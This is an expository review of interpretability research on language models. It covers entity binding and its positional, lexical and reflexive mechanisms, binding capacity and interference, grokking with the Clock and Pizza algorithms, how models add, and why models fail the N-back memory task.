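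They considered two other ways to find the answer. In a lexical mechanism, the model keeps the word in the question and looks for the clause that contains it. In a reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer. The pointer helps because attention heads can only look backwards. When a model reads "Ann loves pie", its vector for "pie" can include information about Ann, but its vector for "Ann" can't include anything about pie. A model asked who loves pie therefore can't search for a name marked "pie", but it can go to "pie", pick up a pointer to Ann, and use that to fetch the name.

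To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of lists like these:

| | Original run | Run that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's vector into the original run at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the vector holds a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second clause of the original list. If it holds the name Ann, the answer should be "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

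With 20 clauses, position determined the answer when the copied vector came from a question about a clause at either end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B, the model studied most closely. Many other answers came from clauses near the one that position predicted, which suggests that the positional information had become imprecise. There were also clear peaks at the answers predicted by the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Departures from a purely positional algorithm therefore came from both noise and other mechanisms.

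The copied vector seems to have held a pointer to the answer "pie", not the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by replacing "pie" in the second list with "cod", a word that wasn't in the original list. The model didn't answer "cod" after the swap, presumably because the pointer had no target in the original list. It did answer "cod" when they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer.

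They then combined the mechanisms in one causal model. If the positional mechanism indicates clause *p*, the lexical mechanism clause *l* and the reflexive mechanism clause *r*, the score for the answer in clause *i* is

score(*i*) = *w*_pos × bell(*i*; *p*, σ(*p*)) + *w*_lex(*l*) if *i* = *l* + *w*_ref(*r*) if *i* = *r*

where bell is a bell curve centred on clause *p*, and σ(*p*) is its width, which can differ between the middle and ends of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour a single clause.

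The probability distributions that this causal model gave over the possible answers were on average 95% similar to Gemma's. A model with only an exact position scored 44%, below the 50% from giving every clause the same probability. Replacing the bell curve with an exact position, but keeping the other two mechanisms, gave 85%. For a list of 20 clauses, the full causal model has 44 adjustable numbers, and the researchers fitted them to 5,600 distributions and tested them on others, so flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the match.

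### What a longer list changes

Longer lists contain more words as well as more pairs, and either could blur the position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by adding irrelevant sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as the list of 20. The results stayed close to those for the shorter lists without padding, so the number of pairs was mainly responsible. But adding 10,000 tokens of padding weakened the lexical mechanism and made position almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause.

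The blurring of position looks like a limit on execution. The bell curve is still centred on the clause that the mechanism indicates, and many of the errors fall nearby. Probes support this explanation, because the model's internal states for different clauses in the middle of the list become harder to tell apart as the list grows. But load also changed the mixture of mechanisms that determined the answer, without any change to the weights. A prediction based only on the positional algorithm found in short lists, with added noise, would therefore have been wrong about much of what happened in long ones.

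One could instead call the whole formula a single algorithm that combines three clues, one of which becomes less precise as the list grows. Both descriptions give the same predictions. It matters for diagnosis that the swap deliberately made the clues disagree, which they don't do when a model simply answers a question. The 20% figure is therefore not the model's accuracy. When the researchers made position agree with the other mechanism the model mainly used for a question, it consistently chose the right clause. A less precise position clue may do little harm as long as another clue is available. When the researchers chose swaps that left the lexical or reflexive mechanism with nothing to find, the model relied on position and its answers scattered.

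### Measuring capacity and interference

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs models can handle. Their lists paired nouns with action words, and the model had to recall the action that went with one of the nouns. They defined K50 as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In 11 models with up to 3 billion weights, it rose with the number of weights *N* roughly as

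K50 = *c* × *N*^0.82

so a model twice the size could handle about 77% more pairs. The exponent is uncertain, with a range from 0.67 to 1.25. A broader but coarser test found that size didn't always help. Models in the Pythia family fell below the halfway point at between 3 and 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million weights or 12 billion. The median was 3 pairs for older models and 16 for newer ones, perhaps because of changes in how developers train them. Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't find this difference in the models with up to 3 billion weights once they had allowed for size, but only three of those models were newer ones.

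They also put 256 irrelevant tokens between the list and the question. By one measure, this roughly halved the models' capacity, and by another it made almost no difference. The measures disagree because the extra text makes it harder to recall even a single pair. Let *g* be the fraction of a model's single-pair performance, above chance, that survives the extra text, and let *r* be the fraction of that remaining performance that survives a longer list. The model then keeps

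*g* × *r*

of its original performance. If *g* is 0.8, this product falls to one half when *r* is still 0.625, which may happen after only a few pairs. Measured against its original performance, the model seems to hold fewer pairs. Measured against its performance with the same extra text and one pair, its capacity is the same as before. A drop in capacity under interference therefore doesn't show that the model has less room for pairs.

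Nor does forgetting a pair show that the model failed to store it. Suppose a model stores the pair with probability *s*, finds a stored pair with probability *a*, and otherwise guesses with a probability *b* of being right. Ravulapalli and Chadha write its recall as

recall = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* × *a*

With *b* at 4%, a model that stores half the pairs and always finds them has 52% recall, and so does a model that stores every pair but finds only half. Lists of right and wrong answers can't distinguish these cases.

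*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) trained probes to read the right action from the internal states of 16 models and looked at the trials that each model got wrong. With eight pairs, the probes were right on about 32% of these trials, averaged over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure. Choosing at random from the listed actions would be right 12.5% of the time. The probes' answers usually changed appropriately when the question named a different noun, so they weren't just detecting which words were on the list.

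The researchers then moved the internal state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. In a related test with six pairs, this adjustment raised the accuracy of all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. Adjustments of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors. The model had therefore stored the right pair in at least some of the cases where it failed.

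The method also made some correct answers wrong. The probes had learned from labelled examples, so they added a way of reading the state that the model lacked. They were also wrong on about two-thirds of the models' errors. In those cases, the pairs may have been missing or stored in a form that a simple probe can't read. The gains depended partly on choosing where to intervene in each model. In a repeat of the experiment with a fixed location, the adjustment corrected at most 19% of the errors in four models from outside the Pythia family.

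Sentence structure can also keep a model from using information it has. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stores the traits of the character it is reading about and those of the previous character in the same vector. A probe can read the previous character's traits, and the model uses them to judge whether neighbouring characters conflict, but it doesn't use them to answer a direct question such as who is tall.

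This may explain why many models, including large ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, have trouble with sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which "food" belongs with both people. These sentences contain only a few facts, so the models probably aren't running out of room for more pairs. They seem more likely to lack a step that would let them use both of the facts stored together. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle the sentences, so the other models' failures don't reflect a general limit on language models.

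Recall also degrades differently between experiments. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a pair's position in the list predicted errors better than the overlap between the models' vectors for the nouns. But recall was best at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end, and the wrong answers didn't tend to come from neighbouring pairs. They put 256 irrelevant tokens after the list, which may have removed the advantage of the last few pairs. The bell curve around the right clause may therefore describe only some kinds of load.

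### Better tracking after further training

In an earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked whether training that improves a model's performance gives it a new algorithm or improves the one it has. They gave models descriptions of seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and Goat and FLoat, two versions of it with further training on arithmetic, were right 82%.

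Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that together could do the task. Some heads worked out the position of the right clause, others passed that position on, and the last group used it to fetch the object. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of the others with their average. Goat still got 73% right and FloAT 72%, both better than the full original model. The heads also played the same roles as before, which suggests that further training had improved the execution of an existing algorithm.

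But those heads account for less than half of the improvement. Both models needed other heads to reach 82%. When the researchers searched each model separately, they found a circuit of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. The added heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones, so they may have made the algorithm more reliable without changing its steps. A third version, Vicuna, was trained on conversations. In it, the original heads reproduced 97% of the full model's accuracy, but that accuracy was only 67%, so there was almost no improvement to explain.

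Prakash and colleagues also copied the output of individual groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but this isn't very informative because that output includes the answer. Llama-7B also improved when it received the output of the heads that pass on the position. This result is more significant because the model still has to use that output to find the object.

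At the time, models seemed to keep track of objects mainly by position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later noted that position had explained models' behaviour rather poorly when there were seven groups. The further training could therefore have strengthened some other mechanism that Prakash and colleagues didn't test for.

Their boxes also kept the same contents throughout, whereas tracking things usually means updating a record of them as they change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) identifies circuits that handle a single swap between boxes. These circuits preserve much of the full model's performance but may leave out backup components, and nobody has yet shown that they also handle several swaps. Handling several swaps would be an important part of the load on a model that has to update its records repeatedly.

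### A general algorithm behind memorised answers

Competition between two methods inside a network is easier to see in modular addition, because researchers can describe both methods in detail. Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this kind of sum with a prime number *P*, typically 113, in place of 12.

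The trained network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, or two o'clock. A network can't simply read off the angles and add them, but it can combine their sines and cosines:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

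Here *w* sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer. With 113 numbers on one circle, the two answers next to the right one would score more than 99.8% of the maximum, so a little noise could cause an error. The network avoids this by using several values of *w*. Answers close together on one circle can be far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

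Memorised answers interfere with this algorithm until training removes them. The network's accuracy on new sums then rises sharply, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues used two measures to study the network before this rise. For one, they kept only the values of *w* that the general algorithm uses, to see how well it worked alone. For the other, they removed only those values. Both measures changed steadily before the rise, so the network had been building the general algorithm while its answers to new sums were still poor.

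*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) places the rise in test performance at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation for why the general algorithm then replaces memorisation: training penalised large weights, and the general algorithm uses weights more efficiently. From this, Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network could also go back from the general algorithm to memorising, which researchers call ungrokking.

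The interference is a failure of execution, if we attribute the general algorithm to the network while its answers depend on both methods. It isn't a bug in the general algorithm, and it isn't a resource limit, because giving the network more of any resource just before the rise wouldn't necessarily help.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm above Clock and found that similar networks often solve the same problem with another one, which they named Pizza. Pizza takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out the answer from the midpoint's direction from the center. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of seven o'clock, or 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2.

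This method fails when two points are on opposite sides of the clock, as 9 and 3 are, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 113 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but numbers that differ by 56 come close. If each step between consecutive numbers is 1/113 of the circle, their midpoint is only 1.4% of the way from the centre to the edge, and a small amount of noise could hide its direction. On a circle where each step is twice as long, the same two numbers are almost next to each other, and their midpoint is close to the edge.

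Zhong and colleagues found that networks often run several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, which may compensate for one another's errors. A single copy's errors are regular enough to look like a bug, but adding copies of the same method can correct them, so the number of copies works like a resource. Changing a network's width or attention strength can also suddenly switch the algorithm it learns between Pizza and Clock. Millière and Rathkopf point out that even a fully trained network may have several such circuits, and a less general one could interfere with a better one.

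The difference between Clock and Pizza may matter less at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, based on an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. But predicting which pairs of numbers a network will confuse still requires knowing which version it uses.

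### How language models add

Ordinary language models learn addition from general text, and researchers disagree about what method they learn. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that these models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make certain answers more likely. In four models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J, they examined neurons, the small units inside a layer that become active for particular patterns of input.

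When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds when the answer is between 150 and 180, and another might respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and together they raise the score of 158 the most. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for the model to do arithmetic correctly. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns.

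Disabling all the neurons that followed a particular pattern reduced accuracy on the matching sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had a smaller effect on other sums. Several patterns supporting each answer could explain the remaining accuracy, although the researchers also found that neurons didn't always respond to every sum that fitted their pattern.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all add using a form of the Clock algorithm. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers copy the spiral representations of the two numbers to the last token, the next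 layers build one for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

To test this, the researchers replaced internal states with the values their formula predicted, and the model could use the substitutes almost as well as the real states. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two spirals. They suspect it uses the same formulas for sines and cosines as the small networks. They found that the spiral for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other models, and they acknowledge that Clock may be one of several methods.

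The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 follows a narrow pattern, but it could also be using a circular representation of numbers that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such representations but regard them as only part of the method. A third account is that one pathway computes the approximate size of the answer and another computes its exact digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies a related task, notes that a model may use heuristics and an exact method together, and that its experiments can't rule out exact computation.

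The evidence also comes mostly from bare sums with small numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a circuit that works for simple prompts but fails on word problems and code, which apparently need extra components. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that their models represent a whole number as one token. Models that split numbers into digits must also have some way to combine the digits.

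### Which errors in addition are bugs?

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. For sums of this size, the model seemed to have suitable rules but apply them too weakly. This is closer to limited execution than to the use of a wrong rule, which the term "bag of heuristics" suggests.

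Larger numbers could change the diagnosis. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does not help with an answer of 2,165, so the model would need more neurons to cover a larger range, as a table would need more rows. But a neuron for answers ending in 8 can apply to numbers of any size. A model might therefore get the last digit of a long sum right by a general rule and the other digits wrong because it has no rule for them. Whether its algorithm counts as wrong depends on whether the task is to add any numbers or only numbers below 1,000, as in the experiment.

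The case for a wrong algorithm is stronger when the errors follow from a specific shortcut. Models usually write numbers from left to right, so they have to allow for carries from columns they haven't written yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel et al., 2025) proposes that they look only one column ahead. To add 147 and 255, such a model would start with the hundreds and check whether the tens produce a carry. Since 4 + 5 is 9, it would write 3. But the units add to 12, and their carry turns the 9 into 10, so the first digit should be 4. The model would answer 302 instead of 402.

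With two numbers made of random digits, the next column adds up to exactly 9 only 10% of the time, so looking one column ahead usually works. Adding more numbers makes it less reliable, because the carries can be larger. With *k* numbers, for *k* up to 10, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to *k* − 1. It can therefore affect the carry out of that column whenever the last digit of the column's total is at least 11 − *k*. The chance of this is

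(*k* − 1) / 10

or 30% for four numbers. Not all of these cases lead to an error, since the model may still guess the right carry.

We can predict from this shortcut which sums will fail and what the wrong digit will be, as we would expect with a bug. Like the chess program that always looks six moves ahead, the shortcut wouldn't improve on a faster machine. The distance it looks ahead could also be called a setting, since looking two columns ahead would apply the same idea without anyone supplying new answers, but an ordinary language model has no such setting for a researcher to change. With the model's current weights, the shortcut is a wrong algorithm for addition, though a shortage of computation may explain why training produced it.

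Some models may switch algorithms as numbers get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The formula assumes that the model works the same way at every length. It fitted the addition errors of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The paper suggests that Pro uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt told the models to split the numbers into digits and follow a set procedure, the formula fitted all three.

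That is good evidence that a changing algorithm caused the erratic pattern, but the prompt both kept Pro to one algorithm and asked for every intermediate step, which gave the model somewhere to store its results. A fairer comparison would let Pro choose its own method but still ask it to write out every step.

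## A worked case: why language models fail the N-back memory task

In the N-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. Given b, k, b, r, k, someone doing 2-back should answer "match" at the second b. They should answer "no match" at the second k, because the letter two places before it is b. That k is a lure, a letter that repeats an earlier one at a nearby but wrong distance. People do much worse as *N* grows, and they make most of their false alarms on lures.

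People find this hard because they have to keep the last few letters in mind and update the list at every step. A language model doesn't have to do this, since every letter stays in its context and its attention heads can access any of them. Yet many language models also get worse as *N* grows and mistake lures for matches.

### A capacity of about three

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5. At each level from 1-back to 3-back they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each sequence. A model that always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time, so they relied mainly on a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

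d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of matches that the model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-matches that it wrongly reports as matches. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A model that reports a match equally often for matches and non-matches has a d′ of 0. A hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of about 1, and rates of 90% and 10% give about 2.6.

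Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the level at which d′ falls to about 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at 3-back, where people also typically start to struggle. Giving the model feedback after each answer or asking it to explain its answers didn't change this, and adding random symbols to the letters made its performance worse. Gong and colleagues suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture and might work somewhat like human working memory.

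Another of their results fits less well with a fixed capacity. In a version of the task with an X in a grid, GPT-3.5 did better when the grid was larger. They suggested that the items might interfere less with one another when there are more possible positions.

### Models doing a different task

A low score at 3-back measures capacity only if the model is trying to do 3-back. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested whether it was by keeping the same letter sequences but changing the form of the answer. The model had to name the letter it was using for comparison, as in "k and b are different". At the second k in the sequence above, a model doing 2-back should name b, while one doing 1-back would name r. Without the named letter, the mistake would be undetectable there, because both models would answer "different".

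Hu and Lewis could then score the same answers against several tasks. They gave a model 2-back instructions and counted how often it named the letter two places back and how often it named the letter one place back. They also wrote out complete sets of correct answers for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each set.

All eight models had an accuracy of 1.00 at 1-back, rounded to two decimal places. At 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, named the right letter only 9% of the time. When Hu and Lewis scored those answers by the 1-back rule, almost all were correct, from the beginning of the sequence to the end. The model also gave 1-back answers the highest probability, even after seeing a full worked example of 2-back. In a separate test with short practice sequences and immediate corrections, it failed to get two answers in a row right in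 ten attempts. The 1-back rule predicts the model's wrong answers, just as a faulty subtraction rule predicts a child's. A larger memory would not have helped, because the model was already carrying out 1-back almost perfectly.

GPT-3.5 was in a middle group, scoring 51% at 2-back and 43% at 3-back. Hu and Lewis studied this group using Gemma 2 27B, which had similar scores. Gemma began with 2-back, but about halfway through the sequence its answers fitted 1-back better. Hu and Lewis then replaced its earlier answers with 1-back ones, and the more they replaced, the more the model continued with 1-back. Correct earlier answers had a much weaker influence. The model seems to have followed the pattern of its earlier mistakes. This explains how a few errors could lead to many, though something else must have caused the first ones.

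The best model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back, where it was still right 57% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 possible letters. At every level below 10-back, it gave the highest probability to the answers for the assigned task, and less to the answers for other tasks the further those tasks were from the assigned one. It therefore seems to have understood the task even though its accuracy declined.

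Some of that decline also came from not understanding the task. When Hu and Lewis first showed the model worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back, it named the right letter at 10-back 72% of the time, up from 57%. The examples made the text much longer, so they should have lowered accuracy if the only problem had been limited capacity.

### Two ways to fail the right task

Researchers have proposed two explanations for failures that remain when a model is doing the right task. According to the precision account, an attention head can't focus sharply enough on the letter *N* places back. The neighbouring positions get scores almost as high as the target's, so the head partly reads the wrong letter. According to the interference account, the head finds the right letter, but information about other letters gets mixed in and disrupts the decision.

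The precision account came from transformers with a single attention layer. Dongyu Gong, who also led the GPT-3.5 study, trained 300 of them for *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). Their average d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. These networks have an unusual handicap because the attention layer outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, from which the final linear step can't determine whether two particular letters are the same. They can detect a match only through changes in how much attention they give to each position.

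In a transformer with two layers and a residual stream, a head in the first layer can copy the letter from *N* places back into the current position, and a later step can compare the two letters directly. Gong trained networks of this kind, and those with learned position encodings made almost no errors (d′ between 6.4 and 7.2 at every level). Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also found that a two-layer transformer could learn to do working memory tasks perfectly. These results rule out the idea that transformers in general have a capacity of about three. The pretrained models Gong tested have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough for the task, but ordinary training didn't give them this solution.

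Gong also trained recurrent networks, which do have to store the letters. As *N* increased, d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8 for an LSTM with 32 numbers in its internal state, but stayed above 7.8 for one with 512. The smaller network does seem to have been short of memory, although Gong had to train the larger one separately.

Xiong and colleagues favoured interference as the explanation for pretrained models. They found that the models store several items in overlapping representations, and that suppressing information about the letters themselves improves performance. But the models' errors were biased towards recent items, a bias that imprecise attention could also cause. Attention averaged over many trials doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model may attend to a different position on the trials it gets wrong.

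### What the heads find

Gong therefore looked at individual errors in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each prompt contained three solved sequences, followed by a test sequence in which all the earlier answers were correct, so the models' own mistakes couldn't build up as they had for Gemma. Gong also checked which N-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them in small models at 4-back or above.

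The models' performance still declined as N increased, with a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, they answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Gong identified the most important attention heads by patching one head at a time between sequences that differed only in the target letter. Gong then counted the top five heads as attending to the target if they gave it at least as much attention as either of its neighbours. When a model missed a true match, these heads failed to attend to the target in a median of only 16% of cases at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In the remaining cases, the heads' output sometimes already favoured the wrong answer, and sometimes favoured the right one but later layers lost that signal.

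Some models don't fit the pattern in the medians. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so five heads may be little evidence of how the whole search works. Gong left GPT-2 Large out of the medians because its top heads didn't attend to the target or its neighbours. The evidence from attention is therefore good for most of the models but weak for the largest.

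In more than 90% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, the heads attended more to a neighbouring position than to the target. Gong argues that the heads attend to whichever position holds an earlier copy of the current letter, which is the target in a true match and a position next to it in a lure. The result might otherwise seem to support the precision account. When the models correctly rejected non-matches, the heads favoured the target only about 25% of the time, which also suggests that they don't simply attend to the position *N* places back.

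If Gong is right, finding the target in a missed match is weaker evidence than it first seems, because a head that attends to another k will attend to the target whenever the target is a k, regardless of distance. The model must then check separately that this k is the right number of places back.

Gong used probes to test whether the models had the information for this check. Each probe was used to distinguish true matches from lures based on the residual stream at the current letter. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen match would get a higher reading than a randomly chosen lure, so guessing would give 0.5. The probes' median scores were 1.00 at 2-back and 0.98 at 3-back, while the models' own preference for "match" over "no match" scored only 0.63 and 0.58.

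The probes also correctly identified a median of 95% of the models' false alarms at 2-back as lures, and 86% at 3-back. The probes did no better than chance on the vector that enters the first layer, so the models' layers must have computed where the matching letter was. The models made little use of this information in their answers.

### Changing the search and the readout

Gong also intervened in the networks at 2-back, 3-back and 4-back to find out what the models use when they answer. One intervention sharpened attention by lowering the temperature of the three most important heads. This should help if the precision account is right.

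To reduce interference, Gong found the 19 directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters. At every layer, Gong removed half of the information along these directions from all the earlier letters except the target. The model still had information about each item's position, but its information about the identity of the non-target letters became much weaker.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
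|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove the same number of random directions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead | −1.54 |
| Replace the top ten heads' output with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |

In the control experiments, replacing the top heads' output with its average hurt performance a lot, while doing the same to random heads did no harm, so Gong was sharpening heads that the models use. Sharpening them had little effect because they were already about as sharp as they should be. When Gong changed the temperature of every head, making attention less sharp worked best in 19 of 30 cases, and making it sharper worked best in only two.

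Removing random directions had almost no effect, so disturbing the residual stream doesn't improve performance in itself. The gain came from weakening the representation of the letters' identity, and it appeared in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N-back level. Across the models with figures for 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed.

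Gong explains this with a simple model of the decision. Suppose *S* is how far the true signal separates matches from non-matches, and *B* is the effect of the other letters on that separation. *B* is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. Let *V* be the random variation that the other letters add, and *Z* the variation from everything else. If a researcher removes a fraction α of the other letters' content, then

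d′ = ( *S* + (1 − α) × *B* ) / √( (1 − α)² × *V* + *Z* )

For example, if *S* is 2, *B* is −0.5, and *V* and *Z* are both 1, d′ is 1.06 with nothing removed and 1.57 with half removed. Removing content reduces both the bias and the variation, whichever head introduced them. Sharpening one head can remove only that head's unwanted content, which is little if the head already gives most of its attention to the target. Complete removal raised d′ by a median of 0.46, a smaller gain than removing half produced, although the formula predicts that complete removal should help most. Gong's model doesn't explain this result.

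The effect was especially large in Qwen2.5-14B, where d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38. That is better than the unmodified model's 2.42 at 2-back. So although the evidence from attention is weak for this model, the intervention suggests that other letters interfere with its answers too.

### A noisy readout or a missing step

These studies point to different causes in different models. The weakest models that Hu and Lewis tested were following the wrong rule, and the middle group drifted towards it. Most of the models Gong tested seem to find the right letter but then go wrong when using it to answer, and neither problem is a limit on how many letters a model can hold.

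It is less clear whether a faulty readout counts as a failure of execution. The models seem to use an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find an earlier copy of the current letter.
2. Work out how far back it is.
3. Answer "match" only if the distance is *N*.

The probes suggest that the models complete the second step. If they attempt the third but other letters interfere with the result, the algorithm is sound and its execution fails. If training never connected the distance to the answer, the third step is missing and the algorithm itself is wrong, as it is for the student who writes down a carry but never adds it.

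In the smallest GPT-2 model, the step looks missing. At 2-back, it answered "match" to 93% of true matches and to 96% of lures one place away. It could have done this just by checking whether the letter had appeared recently. Gong's check for other N-back rules wouldn't catch this, because "appeared recently" isn't an N-back rule. The model still had a respectable d′ of 2.08, because it usually rejected letters that hadn't just appeared. Qwen2.5-14B is a better candidate for failed execution. Its own preferences separated matches from lures with a score of 0.81 at 2-back, so the distance must have influenced its answers somewhat.

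Removing the other letters' identity doesn't distinguish these two cases well. Gong had to know which letter was the target to spare it, and weakening the others also weakens the lures. A model that checked only whether a letter had appeared recently would therefore make fewer false alarms after the intervention and keep its hits, which is the pattern Gong found. A more direct test would be to copy the distance information from a true match into a lure trial and see whether the answer changes. If it did, the model would have a working third step that sometimes gets too weak a signal.

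The probes can't settle this either, since a network may have no equivalent way to read its own states. In practice, the two diagnoses may call for much the same fix, because both imply that sharper attention or a longer context won't help much and that training should strengthen the link between distance and answer.

### Beyond letters

Gong studied only one kind of task, with artificial sequences and models of at most 14 billion weights. Other researchers have found interference in a wider range of models and tasks, though mostly without looking inside the networks.

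Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories. For example, the value for "visual art" might change many times from one painter to another, and the model had to report the last one. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of earlier values. When that number was moderate, most wrong answers were earlier values for the same category.

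To separate interference from length, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with 46. Stream length can't explain the drop, but reporting more categories also required a much longer answer, so interference may not explain all of it. When asked where to find the right values, models correctly identified the end of the stream but then did no better at retrieving them. This resembles Gong's finding that a model can have information about position without using it in its answer.

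Instructions to forget earlier values helped little, and many of the wrong answers were then values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake question and answer partway through, as though one task had ended and another had begun, worked much better. With this change, Gemini Flash 2.0 did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The weights were the same and the text was slightly longer, so the model must have had the capacity to do better than its usual score.

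If all these failures came from one limited store, a model that resisted one kind of interference should resist others. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested this in 39 models by asking for either the first or the last value from the same streams. When each category had appeared 300 times, the models averaged 25% for first values and 3% for last values. Models' scores on the two questions were only weakly correlated (0.21). Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling last ones.

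Chattaraj and Raj attribute the trouble with last values to attention selecting earlier ones, an explanation that competes with Gong's. Their evidence comes from the models' answers, and a model that attended to the right value but misread it could give the same answers. The models they tested favoured early items, whereas those tested by Xiong and colleagues favoured recent ones, so even if interference causes both failures, it doesn't always work in the same direction.

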